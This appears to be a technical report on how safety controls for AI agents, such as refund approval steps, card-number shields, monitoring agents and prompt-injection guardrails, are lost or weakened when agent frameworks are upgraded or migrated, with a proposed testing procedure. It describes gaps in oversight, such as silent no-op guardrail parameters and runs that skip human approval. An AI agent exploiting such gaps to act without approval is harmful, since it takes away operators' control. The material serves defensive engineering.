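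There seems to be no documented case of someone taking over an abandoned agent framework to disable its controls, but one framework's package has changed ownership against its maintainers' wishes. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) told users that the company had lost administrative access to `pyautogen`, the package through which it had published AutoGen. The version then available was unconnected to Microsoft's project. Microsoft attributed the loss of access to a change of ownership "without our involvement" and did not accuse the new publishers of malice. A later release in its repository, labelled "Setup publishing for pyautogen package", suggests that Microsoft got the name back.

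The maintainers of `pyautogen` changed, perhaps twice, but the install command stayed the same. Anyone who had tested an approval step on Microsoft's version and then installed an update had reason to test it again, even if both groups meant well.

Actively maintained packages can also be attacked. Dholakia and Jaffer mention a "supply chain incident" at LiteLLM in March 2026, after which the company hired outside auditors. An abandoned package is more exposed in one respect, because it may have no maintainer left to notice a strange release and remove it.

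### The case for freezing a version

Many teams "pin" a dependency, which means they tell the installer to use one exact version. Pinning protects against a hostile update if the pinned version predates the takeover. It also preserves behaviour the team has tested, which matters because ordinary updates can change a safety control substantially.

LiteLLM's Lakera guardrail has a setting called `block`. In earlier versions, if the guardrail found only personal data, it masked the data and let the request continue. According to LiteLLM, `block` now rejects the whole request, and operators who want the old behaviour must choose `mask`. If a shop upgraded without noticing the change, its customers would start getting errors when they typed an email address. LiteLLM *v1.99.0* turned on audit logging by default for paying LiteLLM customers who had never set it. This probably improves oversight,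 but a shop on a paid plan would begin storing records it had not planned for.

Changes like these can arrive in minor releases. LiteLLM 1.90.0 began requiring an exact match in searches for access keys, where part of a name had been enough before. The developers did this to stop users from finding each other's keys. If a company used a script to find and revoke a former employee's keys by partial name, the script could have missed some after the upgrade.

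Pinning a version also preserves its mistakes. According to LiteLLM's *v1.100.0*, the gateway now enforces the sets of tools that operators attach to teams, organisations and users. If an earlier version enforced them less strictly, an operator who pinned it may have a restriction that lets some forbidden calls through. Tests might not reveal this, because a suite that passed before the pin will keep passing.

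A team can pin the software it installs, but OpenAI can still change its interfaces and attackers can still change their techniques. The longer the team waits, the more changes it has to accept at once when either of these forces an upgrade, and the harder it is to work out which change broke a control.

Some maintainers offer long-term support, in which an older version keeps getting repairs but few other changes. LiteLLM's *Changelog* lists the same billing fix in version 1.111.1 and in the long-term version 1.108.21. LangChain has designated version 1.0 for long-term support and promises at least a year of maintenance after 2.0 is released. A team can pin one of these versions, test each patch before installing it, and avoid most changes in behaviour. This seems better than freezing everything or upgrading automatically, but it works only while somebody publishes the patches.

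A project with no recent changes may also simply be finished. A function that looks for card numbers in text needs no network connection or model, and the format of card numbers rarely changes. The same is true of the refund hook's check for amounts above 500. Developers can reasonably leave such code alone for years. The framework that supplies the amount still needs upkeep, so a team that wants to freeze its refund rule would do well to keep the rule in its own small module. The team can then replace the framework without rewriting the rule.

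## Controls that change behaviour when moved to a new framework

If the online shop leaves its old framework, its developers have to rebuild the refund check on the new one. Maintainers often publish a migration guide that pairs old names with new ones, but the developers can translate every line correctly and still end up with a weaker check.

### From one tool round to many

Microsoft's guide for moving from AutoGen to Agent Framework describes a default that differs between the two. In both frameworks, a developer creates an agent from a model client, instructions and a list of tools, and the code looks almost identical. AutoGen's `AssistantAgent` makes one round of tool calls and then returns control to the developer's program, unless the developer raises `max_tool_iterations` from its default of 1. Agent Framework's `Agent` keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer.

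Suppose the shop built its agent on AutoGen with the default setting, and an employee reads the result of each run before starting the next. When the customer writes about the $620 coffee machine, the agent looks up the order and stops. The model requests the refund only after the employee has read the order and told the agent to go on. The employee can step in after every round, although nobody designed this as an approval step.

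After a line-by-line move to Agent Framework, the agent looks up the order in one round, sends the refund in the next and then writes its apology. The employee sees nothing until the refund has been sent. A confused or manipulated agent could continue until it reached the framework's loop limit. Microsoft mentions "built-in safety mechanisms to prevent infinite loops" in the guide but gives no figure, so a team has to look up the default in the version it installs or set its own limit. *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, an independent guide checked against version 1.2.2 of the core package, uses a `max_iterations` of 5 in an example. With that limit, the agent could run up to five rounds, compared with one under AutoGen's default.

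The agent can take more actions than there are rounds, because the model may request several tools at once. Agent Framework has a separate limit on tool calls, `max_function_calls`, but checks the total only after each batch. If the limit is 20 and the model requests 15 refunds in each of two rounds, all 30 go through. AutoGen's default did not limit the size of a batch either.

The old default had other weaknesses as a safeguard. If the customer's message contains everything the refund tool needs, the model can request the refund in the first round. In an AutoGen team, where several agents take turns, the next agent may start without anyone checking what the last one did. Microsoft's guide describes the one-round limit as default behaviour, not as a safety feature. Some users may still have relied on it, perhaps without realising, and they would have had no reason to list it among the controls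 to move. The new default also has a benefit, since an agent that stops after every lookup can't finish much work by itself.

### Adding an approval step

Agent Framework offers a more dependable way to involve a person. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that a developer can set `approval_mode="always_require"` on a tool. When the model requests that tool, the framework ends the run with a request for approval instead of executing the call. The developer's program has to show the request to someone and pass the answer back in a new run.

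For refunds, this control is stronger than the accidental pause in AutoGen because it always comes before the money leaves, whichever round the agent has reached. If the shop's program ignores the request, the control fails closed and the customer gets no refund.

But the developer has to switch it on. *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)* and Mintlify's *Tools API Reference* both list `"never_require"` as the default. Microsoft's tutorial uses this setting for one tool, with a comment that doing so keeps the sample short and that developers should use `"always_require"` in production.

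Another sample in the tutorial contains the line `user_approval = True`, followed by a comment that the developer should replace it with real input. If the shop copied the sample without replacing that line, its logs would contain a request and an approval for every refund, even though no employee had looked at any of the refunds.

The setting also applies to every call of a tool, so a $20 refund would wait for an employee's approval just as a $620 one would. The shop could keep its $500 limit by splitting the tool in two. One version would refuse any amount above $500, and the other would always require approval.

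Microsoft's migration guide demonstrates human approval differently, with a workflow that runs an agent, passes its text to a reviewer step and then asks a person to approve that text. This works well for an agent that drafts articles. In the shop, however, the agent would already have run its tools by then, and the employee would be approving a message that told the customer the refund was on its way.

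### Other controls in the move from AutoGen

| Control | AutoGen | Agent Framework | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | A person answers during the run, or between one run and the next | The developer requires approval for a tool, or adds a pause to a workflow | The developer adds neither |
| Termination conditions | A team can stop after a set number of messages | Some team types have limits on rounds | The same number now allows more activity |
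| Conversation state | The agent keeps the history | The agent starts afresh unless the program passes it a session | The agent does not know about an earlier refund |
| Code execution | Code can run on the developer's own machines | The guide offers a code interpreter hosted by the model provider | The developer no longer controls the sandbox |
| Filters | No middleware, by Microsoft's account | Middleware can check agent runs, model calls and tool calls | The developer assumes that the framework supplies the checks |

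In the guide, Microsoft understates AutoGen's support for human input, writing that its teams run continuously and have no built-in way to pause for a person. But in AutoGen's documentation, Microsoft describes two ways to involve one. A developer can add a `UserProxyAgent`, which asks a person for input during the run, or let the run end and pass the person's reply to the next run. Microsoft also documents a `max_turns` setting that stops a team after a given number of turns and keeps its conversation for later. A developer who believed the guide might drop a working pause during the move, thinking there was none to carry over.

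Termination conditions are hard to translate because the two frameworks count different things. In one example, Microsoft replaces a limit of 20 messages with a limit of 20 rounds, plus limits on how often the team may stall or start over. A round can involve more than one message, so the new team may do more before it stops.

In another example, three AutoGen agents take turns until they have produced ten messages. The Agent Framework version sends the conversation through each agent once and has no message limit. Suppose the shop's agents are a writer, a fact-checker and a refund-policy checker. In AutoGen, the writer gets another turn after the checkers flag problems. In the new version, the policy checker goes last, so no agent revises the answer. The developers could keep the repeated turns by using Agent Framework's group chat, which accepts a limit on rounds and a custom stopping condition.

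A control can also depend on conversation history. If the shop allows $500 of refunds per conversation and a customer asks for $400 twice, an AutoGen agent has the first refund in its history when the second request arrives. The new agent has it only if the shop's program passes the same session object to both runs. The new default is safer in another respect, because an agent that keeps no history can't mix up two customers' conversations.

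Some AutoGen teams include an agent that monitors the others. This works because AutoGen broadcasts each message to the whole team. In an Agent Framework workflow, messages travel only along connections the developer has defined, so a monitoring agent receives nothing from steps that aren't connected to it. The workflow still runs normally even when the monitoring agent misses these messages.

A check can also move from one component to another. In one of the guide's AutoGen examples, an editor runs only if the reviewer's message contains the word "approve". In the new version, the editor always runs, and its own code checks whether the message starts with "approve:". The new test is stricter about wording, since "I can't approve this" would have passed the old one. But the protection now depends on the editor's code. If a developer reused the pattern, replaced the editor with a payment step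 and left out the check, payments would go through whether or not the reviewer had approved them.

Microsoft's guide listed a local option for code execution as planned, and a later edition still did. In June, Microsoft (2026) described an approach called CodeAct, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and the framework runs it in a sandbox called Hyperlight. In a test that computed order totals with dozens of tool calls, this cut the time from 27.8 to 13.2 seconds. It also makes a count of tool rounds even less informative, because one program can make many calls. Microsoft's sample code sets approval to `"never_require"` here too.

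### Improvements, and more changes on the way to version 1.0

Middleware is the largest gain for anyone leaving AutoGen. In Microsoft's example, a function runs before each tool call and blocks it if the arguments contain the word "password". The shop could use the same hook to read the refund amount.

Workflows can also save their progress in checkpoints, so that an unanswered approval request survives a restart. In Microsoft's version for Azure Functions, a workflow can wait a set time for a person's answer and reject the action if none comes.

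Microsoft's *Python 2026 Significant Changes Guide* records repeated changes to these features before version 1.0. Such changes are to be expected in preview software, but a team that moved in February, when Microsoft was urging Semantic Kernel users to do so, had more work in March. That month, Microsoft changed the order in which chat middleware runs, so that it runs around every call to the model instead of once around the whole tool loop.

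This change improves a guardrail against prompt injection. Suppose an attacker has hidden instructions in an order note. Previously, the guardrail checked the customer's message but did not run inside the loop, where the lookup tool passed the note to the model. Now the guardrail runs again before the model receives the note.

The same change could affect a control that counts requests. If the shop used chat middleware to limit each customer to ten requests an hour, the request about the coffee machine would now count as three, one for each call to the model. Customers would reach the limit sooner, and the shop might respond by raising it too high.

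In January, Agent Framework began raising an error when a model's answer does not fit the structure the developer requested. That structure might include a field that states whether a message is safe. Previously, the framework returned an empty value without an error, so a guardrail that blocked messages only when it received the verdict "unsafe" would have let the message through. Whether the message is blocked still depends on how the developer handles the error.

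Microsoft also fixed a bug in the framework's agent for GitHub Copilot. The agent accepted a list of context providers, which are components that can add instructions before each run, but silently ignored them. If a team had used one to add its refund rules, those rules would have been missing from the prompt until the team upgraded to version 1.0. They would then have taken effect without any change to the team's own code.

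Microsoft redesigned the checkpoint format in February and told users to migrate or regenerate old checkpoints before resuming their workflows. If the shop had refunds waiting for approval, it would have been wise to settle them before upgrading. The framework also does not read settings from a `.env` file, a common place to keep them, unless the developer loads the file. Microsoft's migration guide recommends turning on logging with the setting `ENABLE_OTEL=true`. If the shop put that line in a `.env` file but never loaded it, the agent would run as usual but record no traces.

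Other breaks are obvious. Code copied from the human approval example in one edition of the migration guide fails as soon as it starts, because the example still imports `RequestInfoEvent`, a class Microsoft removed in February 2026.

### Approval steps in LangGraph v1

LangChain's move to version 1 of LangGraph, its library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, was less disruptive. LangChain's *LangGraph v1 migration guide* lists only one breaking change, the end of support for Python 3.9. LangChain also deprecated `create_react_agent`, the older function for building a standard agent, in favour of `create_agent`.

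LangChain has renamed the approval types and moved them into its middleware. `HumanInterrupt`, which represented a request to a reviewer, becomes `HITLRequest`. `HumanInterruptConfig` and `ActionRequest` both become `InterruptOnConfig`. Because two old types map to one new type, a developer can't safely convert this code by search and replace. LangChain's migration guide opens with instructions for a coding assistant, the last of which is to flag anything that can't be migrated automatically. Approval code is worth a person's review even if the assistant flags nothing.

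LangChain also tells developers to remove `ValidationNode`, a step that checked the arguments of a tool call, because `create_agent` validates tool input itself. The two are equivalent if they check the same things. Suppose the shop had given `ValidationNode` a separate description of a valid refund, with a maximum of $500, while the tool itself accepted any number. After the move, `create_agent` would check only that the amount was a number, and would allow a $620 refund. The developers would need to copy the maximum into the tool's own definition before removing the node.

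An approval step in LangGraph calls `interrupt()` to pause the run for a reviewer. It also needs a checkpointer to save the run's state, an identifier to find that state again, and a `Command` to carry the reviewer's decision back into the graph. LangChain states that `interrupt()`, `Command` and existing checkpointers work unchanged in version 1, so a team that built its own graph can keep its approval step as it is.

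A team that rebuilds its agent with `create_agent` has to give the new agent a checkpointer too. The `MemorySaver` checkpointer keeps everything in the program's memory, which is convenient for testing, but a restart would erase every refund waiting for approval.

### NeMo Guardrails and LangChain 1.x

A company that buys or installs a guardrail may face an unplanned migration when software the guardrail depends on changes. NVIDIA's open-source guardrail library, NeMo Guardrails, relied on LangChain to communicate with models, so its developers had to adapt it when LangChain reorganised its packages for version 1. In October 2025, Pouyanpi (2025) proposed the necessary changes in pull request 1472 of NVIDIA's repository.

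Rails can call actions, pieces of code that look something up or run a check. Users could previously supply an action as a `Chain`, LangChain's older format for a fixed sequence of steps. Pouyanpi removed this option and told users to rewrite such actions as `Runnable` objects, the format LangChain now recommends. A company that had written its own content check as a `Chain` would have to rewrite it before upgrading.

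The proposal gave users conflicting information about this. Pouyanpi listed the removal as a breaking change, but a notice added to the documentation described `Chain` support as deprecated and due for removal "in a future release". Someone who read only the notice could have upgraded believing that an old check would still run.

Greptile, an automated code reviewer, examined the draft twice and rated its confidence at 2 out of 5 each time. In the first review, it reported a missing import that would crash part of the code for Hugging Face models. It also reported that a program for evaluating fact-checking treated the model's reply as plain text, when the reply was a message object containing the text.

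In the second round, Greptile found a possible fault in the hallucination rail, which asks the model for several more answers and compares them with the original. The new code looked up the model's settings under a name that exists only in version 2 of Pydantic, a data validation library, so the check would stop with an error for a model class built on version 1.

The existing tests might not have caught this. According to a coverage report on the pull request, they ran only a third of the changed lines in the hallucination rail and about a ninth of those in the fact-checking evaluation.

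Greptile's findings still need checking, because some of its advice was wrong. It recommended importing a class from a module that Pouyanpi's code already imported it from on that line. It also flagged the version limit `<2.0.0` as exposing users to breaking changes in LangChain 2, although that limit excludes LangChain 2.

The developers probably fixed the two faults from the first round before any release. In its second review, Greptile gave the Hugging Face file full marks and described the fact-checking code as reading the text inside the message. It is less clear whether the developers fixed the Pydantic problem. Pouyanpi assigned the work to version 0.19.0, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for versions 0.21.0 and 0.22.0 do not list a fix. The developers may have corrected the code before release, or decided that no supported model would trigger the error.

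NVIDIA confirmed two other faults when it fixed them in version 0.21.0, though it did not connect either with the move to LangChain 1.x. One was in an integration with Guardrails AI, a separate product. Users had written rails that read a result named `valid`, but the integration supplied no result with that name.

The other fault affected new middleware that runs NeMo's rails inside LangChain agents. When a rail modified a message, for instance by removing a card number, the middleware silently dropped content. The fix replaces the original message with the modified text, which suggests that the middleware had been dropping the modified text. NVIDIA released the middleware and the fix in the same version, so the fault may have affected only people who used a development copy.

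NVIDIA made LangChain optional in version 0.22.0 of NeMo Guardrails. The library now includes its own client for services that follow OpenAI's interface, and most existing configurations work without changes. Users whose models come from Anthropic, Cohere or Google's Vertex AI have to turn on the LangChain connection and install the matching package. The new middleware still requires LangChain. Many users will therefore be less exposed to LangChain's next major release, but only after two substantial changes to their guardrail library.

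### Classifying the changes

A team can sort the effects of a migration into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Nothing in the new system does the job | The employee no longer gets a chance to step in after each tool round |
| Weaker | The control works in fewer cases, or too late in some | The employee approves the agent's message after the refund |
| Equivalent | The control gives the same protection under the same conditions | `interrupt()` in a team's own LangGraph graph |
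| Stronger | The control covers more cases or fails more safely | A guardrail in chat middleware also checks tool results |
| Moved to another party | Someone else now runs or maintains the control | The model provider runs the sandbox for code |

A control's class depends on its purpose. Microsoft's reordering of chat middleware strengthened a guardrail against prompt injection but disrupted a request limit, although both used the same hook. It is therefore better to classify guarantees than components. An example of a guarantee is "no refund above $500 leaves without an employee's approval". A team that starts from guarantees is also more likely to notice AutoGen's one-round default, because someone has to explain what made each guarantee hold in the old system.

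"Equivalent" is the easiest class to assign by mistake. A migration guide that lists two features in the same table row suggests that they have a similar purpose, but `ValidationNode` and its replacement can still handle a single number differently. Until the team has compared them on its own rules, it is safer to treat the class as unknown.

A control may get better or worse when another party takes it over. A model provider may well run a safer sandbox than a small company could, but the company can't inspect that sandbox or keep an old version, and the provider can retire it. Responsibility can also move from the provider to its customers, as it did when OpenAI shut down its Assistants API and left them to run the tool loop themselves.

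## Controls that the framework itself removes

A team that stays on the same framework can still lose a safety control if the maintainers delete it in a later version. The clearest documented example is Llama Stack, the agent server that became OGX. Its maintainers let applications choose shields for each request, then proposed deleting shields altogether, and later released a different mechanism.

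### Shields on the server

A shield was a named check that ran on the server. RHPDS's *Shields with Llama Stack*, a Red Hat tutorial, describes shields acting on the user's message, the input to a tool and the agent's answer. A classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard usually performed the check.

Llama Stack's original Agents API let a developer create an agent on the server with two lists, `input_shields` and `output_shields`, which the server stored with the agent's model and instructions. Suppose the online shop put a shield named `card_numbers` in both lists. The shop's website then sent only the agent's identifier and the customer's message. The server ran the shield each time, so the programmer who built the chat window didn't need to know that it existed.

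### From the agent to the request

In 2025 the maintainers deprecated the Agents API in favour of the Responses API, in which the application sends its configuration with every request. *Configure Safety Shields*, a third-party guide from fips-agents, shows how this worked for shields. The operator registered a shield in the server's configuration file, and the agent requested it by name, as in `guardrails: ["shield-id"]`. The server checked the input and the model's output, and refused the turn if the shield detected a violation.

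The operator still decided which shields existed, but the author of each request now decided whether any of them ran. Suppose the shop has a website chat, a phone app and a nightly script that answers emails. The `guardrails` parameter is optional, so if the script's developer forgets it, the server accepts the request and runs no shield.

A developer could also forget shields under the Agents API by creating an agent without any, but a reviewer could find that mistake by looking at the agents on the server. Now the reviewer has to check every program that sends requests. An advantage of the newer arrangement is that the setting is in the application's code, where version control records who removed it. The shop could also restore central control by sending all its requests through a small service that adds the guardrail.

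The request parameter was originally named `shields`, but Llama Stack replaced that name with `guardrails` in its specification instead of supporting both. If a server ignored the old name, a program that still used it would get answers that no shield had checked. OGX now has a stability policy that treats a rename in a stable interface as a deprecation, so the maintainers must add the new name and keep the old one working for a time.

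Operators also received a notice about shields, but it was easy to misread. Llama Stack marked the calls for registering and unregistering shields as deprecated, along with the equivalent calls for models, datasets and other resources. The maintainers described this as a first step towards moving such operations to a separate `/admin` address, so an operator who read the notice could reasonably have expected to update an address rather than lose shields.

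### The Red Hat team's shield

Newer versions also caused problems for shields that still existed. A Red Hat team working on a developer platform used a shield from another Red Hat project, Lightspeed Core, to validate the questions users asked its assistant. The team ran the shield on version 0.2 of Llama Stack. On newer versions, the team found that the whole conversation passed through the shield character by character as the text streamed, with inconsistent results.

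If the shop's customer types "Can I return a coffee machine?", a classifier that receives only "Can I re" has too little text to distinguish a question about a return from one about a recipe. It may reject an acceptable question early or change its classification as more text arrives. The team suspected that Llama Stack had restricted what shields could do, but the team's task description does not confirm the cause.

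After talking to other teams, the developers asked how restrictive the assistant should be. They noted that another assistant, Ask Red Hat, had guardrails against harmful topics and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) but no hard limits on subject matter. Dropping a topic limit may be sensible for an assistant that helps software developers, but a team in this position should ask why it added the limit, because the shield's technical problems are little evidence of whether the limit was useful.

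### The proposal to delete shields

On March 25, 2026, Sébastien Han of Red Hat opened a pull request to remove the whole system, *refactor!: remove Safety/Shields API and all connected code* (Han, 2026). It would change 149 files and shorten the code by 10,642 lines. It would remove all seven safety providers, the components that connect shields to Llama Guard and other classifiers. It would also remove the safety tests and the code that runs guardrails inside the agent loop and records safety events.

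The first version left one piece in place, the `guardrails` parameter of the function that handles a Responses request. Han's commit message described the parameter as "now a no-op" and added, "The Responses API continues to work without safety."

This is a silent no-op. Suppose the shop had installed that version, and a customer typed a card number into the chat. The shop's program would send the message with `guardrails: ["card_numbers"]`, as before. The server would accept the parameter, ignore it and pass the card number to the model. The customer would get a normal answer. A colleague who reviewed the shop's code would still see the guardrail in the request, and a dashboard that counted blocked messages would show zero, which could also mean that nobody had typed a card number.

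A framework may keep a parameter after removing its function so that existing programs keep working. This does little harm if the parameter was a performance hint. But a caller who asks for a guardrail is asking the server not to answer without a check. Although an error would interrupt the shop's service, the shop would then know that the check was gone.

Later commits on Han's branch also removed the parameter, along with the method that produced a refusal when a guardrail found a violation. Whether this is safer depends on how the server handles a parameter it doesn't recognise. Applications often send `guardrails` through `extra_body`, a field in OpenAI's client library for settings outside OpenAI's own interface. The library doesn't check the field's contents, so if the server also ignored unknown settings, the shop would be no better off than with the no-op.

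Besides the shields, Han removed references to `safety_identifier`, a field in OpenAI's interface that lets an application give each end user a stable label so OpenAI can trace misuse to one user. Han wrote in a commit message that the branch was removing all safety-related code. Other contributors were still adding safety features to the main version, including a function that validated the safety configuration, and Han had to delete these additions each time the two versions were merged.

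The pull request was still a draft on April 1, so the no-op is evidence of what maintainers may propose, not of harm to anyone. There appears to be no report of anyone running a released version of Llama Stack that accepted `guardrails` and ignored it.

### What 226 passing tests can show

Han reported in the summary that 226 unit tests, which check small parts of a program in isolation, passed after more than 10,000 lines were deleted. This is useful evidence that the tested parts of the server still work without the deleted code.

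The result "226 unit tests pass" is not evidence about guardrails, because Han had deleted the tests that covered them. In one remaining test, which had used a shield's identifier as an example, Han replaced it with the identifier of a document store. The result doesn't show how many tests were deleted, so a reader who saw only that might assume that the server still did everything it had done before.

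Developers normally delete a feature's tests along with the feature, since those tests can no longer pass. Han could have added a test that sent a request with `guardrails` and expected an error, which the no-op version would have failed. Users who rely on the maintainers' tests could miss the same problem, so they need their own tests to check that prohibited messages are blocked.

OGX's stability policy might not have prevented the no-op either. The policy lists changes that count as breaking for a stable data type, such as renaming a field, changing its type or rejecting previously accepted values. It does not list a field that keeps its name and type but stops having an effect. Under these rules, starting to reject `guardrails` would be a breaking change, but ignoring it, which is less safe, could count as compatible. A maintainer could still object that the behaviour had changed.

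The automated checks have a similar gap. They test whether older configuration files still load, and they run integration tests, which exercise several parts of the server together. The checks would catch a lost guardrail only if an integration test covered it. OGX also lets a pull request bypass failing interface checks once a maintainer has acknowledged that the change is breaking. The exclamation mark in Han's title is one of the project's ways to announce a breaking change.

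### Guardrails in OGX 1.0

Llama Stack became OGX in spring 2026. In the announcement, OGX told users that "the server API itself is unchanged" and that applications using the server over a network would not need new code. Version 1.0 followed two weeks later, in May.

OGX described a different guardrail mechanism for that version. The operator enters the address of a moderation service in a setting named `moderation_endpoint`, and each request that should be checked includes `guardrails: True`. OGX calls the service while the model generates its answer and blocks content the service flags.

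| Interface | Who chooses the check | What the application sends | What happens if the application leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents API | The developer who creates the agent | The agent's identifier | The server still runs the agent's shields |
| Responses API with shields | The developer of each request, from the operator's list | The names of the shields | No shield runs |
| OGX 1.0 | The operator, for the whole server | `guardrails: True` | The guardrail does not run |

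Under the new design, a request can no longer specify which safety check to run. Suppose the shop used one shield to find card numbers in customers' messages and another to find dangerous code written by an internal programming agent. In OGX's instructions for 1.0, the server has one moderation address and a request can only turn guardrails on or off, so the moderation service would have to select the check. If the shop connected a general classifier for violence and hate speech, the classifier would probably let card numbers through even with guardrails on.

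The maintainers can't have released the April 1 version of Han's proposal unchanged, because that version had no guardrail parameter and OGX 1.0 has one. They either kept a place for guardrails in the agent loop or put one back. It is unclear from OGX's documentation whether they also deleted the old shield registry and the seven providers. OGX's *API Providers* still lists seven safety backends, including Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, but it may be out of date, since it gives 15 vector stores where the 1.0 announcement gives 21. The stability policy also mentions safety providers and shields, but the maintainers wrote it before 1.0.

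Companies that package the server add to the confusion. Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety*, part of the documentation for its OpenShift AI platform, tells operators to register a shield on an OGX server by sending a request to `/v1/shields`, then test it by sending sample messages to `/v1/safety/run-shield`. In Red Hat's example, the shield detects an email address, a US social security number and a card number. Red Hat's customers may still have working shields, because a vendor can ship an older version or add its own components.

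That test calls the shield directly, so it would show the shop that `card_numbers` recognises a card number, but not that the website's requests pass through it. An agent that never uses the shield would remain unprotected even if the test succeeded.

An operator can check whether the registry exists by requesting `/v1/shields` from the installed server. If the server lacks that endpoint, the request will fail, and so will any script that registers shields at startup. This is a fairly safe way for a feature to disappear, because the operator gets an error before customers start sending messages.

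The effect of old requests to the agent is harder to predict. Suppose the shop upgrades to OGX 1.0 and its website still sends `guardrails: ["card_numbers"]`. If the server requires a true-or-false value, it will reject the request, and the shop will know that something has changed. If the server treats any non-empty list as true, it will call the moderation service, which may not look for card numbers at all. If it ignores values it can't interpret, the message will reach the model unchecked. OGX does not document which of these happens, so the shop would have to test the request on the exact version it plans to use. It would also need to test `guardrails: True` with no moderation service configured, since a new installation could easily lack one.

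### What users were told

Users who relied on the announcements had few reminders to check any of this. In the 1.0 post, OGX listed interfaces and components it had removed, including the fine-tuning API, the Agents API and two model providers. The list did not include shields. The post gave instructions for guardrails further down, among the server's features, without comparing them to the earlier method.

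Red Hat's *Llama Stack to OGX migration* also does not mention shields or guardrails. It has tables of old and new names for components, environment variables and status fields, and shows how to replace the old server with the new one. Its verification step is to check that the new server is ready, but a server can be ready with no guardrail configured. The omission would matter less if shields worked exactly as before in Red Hat's version, though a sentence confirming that would still have been useful.

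The time available to react can also be short. Under OGX's policy, a stable route deprecated in one minor release must remain available throughout the next one, and the release notes must mention its removal. OGX published version 1.5.0 on October 9, about five months after 1.0, or roughly one minor release a month. A route deprecated in version 1.3 could therefore disappear in version 1.5, about two months later. Even the projects in the npm study that responded to ordinary updates took far longer than that on average. Interfaces that OGX labels alpha or beta have no minimum period.

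### Whether enforcement belongs in the platform

Han argued that the platform around the server handles safety enforcement better than the server does, and gave guardrails orchestrators and NeMo Guardrails as examples. An orchestrator is a separate service that sends text to several detectors and combines their results. Han has a good case. Llama Stack's maintainers had to support seven safety providers alongside everything else in the server, whereas a specialised service can have its own maintainers. It can also serve all of a company's frameworks, so the company doesn't have to configure the same rule in each one.

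In May, OGX (2026) made a related argument that once all of a company's agents use one server, the server can control which models and tools each team may reach, so that controls are not "scattered across framework configs". The platform in this argument is OGX itself. The argument is compatible with the previous one because it concerns access, while the previous one concerns content, but a reader who learns that "the platform" handles safety still has to ask which component does it.

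Content checks are harder to move outside the server, though, because OGX's main selling point is that it runs the agent loop there. A guardrail between the shop's website and OGX would check only the customer's message and the final reply, so it would miss any instructions hidden in an order note that a lookup tool returned in between. The shop could add checks between OGX and the model, and between OGX and its tools, but it would then have three connections to maintain instead of one setting. The inline call in OGX 1.0 is a reasonable compromise, because the server calls the guardrail during generation but someone else maintains it.

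Smaller teams may not have a platform in this sense. A team of two developers may have chosen Llama Stack partly because it came with shields, and using an orchestrator instead would give them another service to run. The bundled shields could also require extra hardware. In fips-agents' guide, the Llama Guard shield needs a second graphics processor with at least 48 gigabytes of memory, although the simpler code scanner needs no additional model.

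The order of the steps matters more than where the check ends up. If the shop connects a moderation service, confirms that it blocks card numbers and only then upgrades, it may have better protection than before. If it upgrades first, it has no check until someone notices. Maintainers can encourage the safer order by keeping the old mechanism for a while after the new one is available, or by preventing the server from starting when its configuration still contains shields it can't run.

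### LangChain's ConstitutionalChain

LangChain retired a safety feature more carefully. Its `ConstitutionalChain` had a model review its own answers against principles written by the developer. The shop might supply the principle "Do not promise a refund before the shop has approved it." The chain would generate an answer, ask the model to criticise it under that principle, and ask for a revised answer if the model found a problem. This affects only what the agent writes, so it would not stop a call to `issue_refund`.

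In 2024 LangChain deprecated the class and said version 1.0 would remove it. Programs that used the class then produced a warning. LangChain also added a worked replacement in LangGraph to its reference documentation, with code for the same cycle of answer, criticism and revision. Under version 1.0, released in October 2025, a program that imported the class from its old location stopped with an error. Developers who weren't ready to rewrite their code could install `langchain-classic` and import the class from there.

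The old chain skipped the revision if the model's criticism contained the phrase "no critique needed", whereas the replacement asks the model for a separate true-or-false value. This should be more reliable, since a model can approve an answer in other words, but a team still has to test it with its own principles. Once a developer has copied the recipe into the team's code, LangChain's later corrections won't reach it automatically. A warning helps only if someone reads it, and Zhong and colleagues' survey suggests that many users miss such notices.

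LangChain's control was also easier to preserve. `ConstitutionalChain` was a self-contained class that ran inside the user's program, so LangChain could move it to another package and users could copy it. Llama Stack's guardrail checks were part of the server's agent loop, so without a similar package from the maintainers, a team that wanted to keep the checks after their removal would have had to stay on an old version or maintain a fork of the server.

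## Testing whether a control still works after migration

A migrated agent can answer customers and send refunds without its refund check. To find out whether the check survived, the shop has to try to get a forbidden refund past it. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. List the old system's controls, including pauses and limits that nobody designed as controls.
2. Write down what each control guarantees, without naming a framework.
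3. Give the old and new systems the same inputs.
4. Compare what the two systems do and ignore differences in wording.
5. Remove each control on purpose and check that a test fails.
6. Repeat the most important tests in production.

No study seems to have tested the whole procedure on an agent framework. The evidence for individual steps comes from research on agent testing and on ordinary software.

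### Writing down what each control guarantees

Developers often test a control by checking that the framework called a certain hook. After a migration that hook no longer exists, so they have to rewrite the test along with the code, and may build the same misunderstanding into both. If the test instead checks a guarantee that doesn't mention any framework, they can run the same test before and after the migration.

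| Control | Guarantee | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step | No refund above $500 reaches the payment company without an employee's recorded approval | One such refund |
| Card-number filter | No message to the model provider contains a card number | One such message |
| Prompt-injection guardrail | The guardrail stops at least 98% of planted instructions | A measured rate clearly below 98% |
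| Log | Every refund at the payment company has a matching record in the shop's log | One refund without a record |

If a team hasn't written down what a control guarantees, its tests will mostly find crashes. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, notes that automatically generated tests miss silent changes in behaviour when they have no explicit specification to check against. Such changes are common in agent frameworks. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) classified 5,669 bug reports from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, and in 76% of them the main symptom was that the software did the wrong thing.

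### Running the old and new systems side by side

The shop can take test inputs from past conversations, with personal details removed, and add cases near the edge of each rule. For refunds, these might be single requests for $499, $500, $501 and $620, and two requests for $400 in one conversation. Both systems should use the same model, so any difference in results probably comes from the framework.

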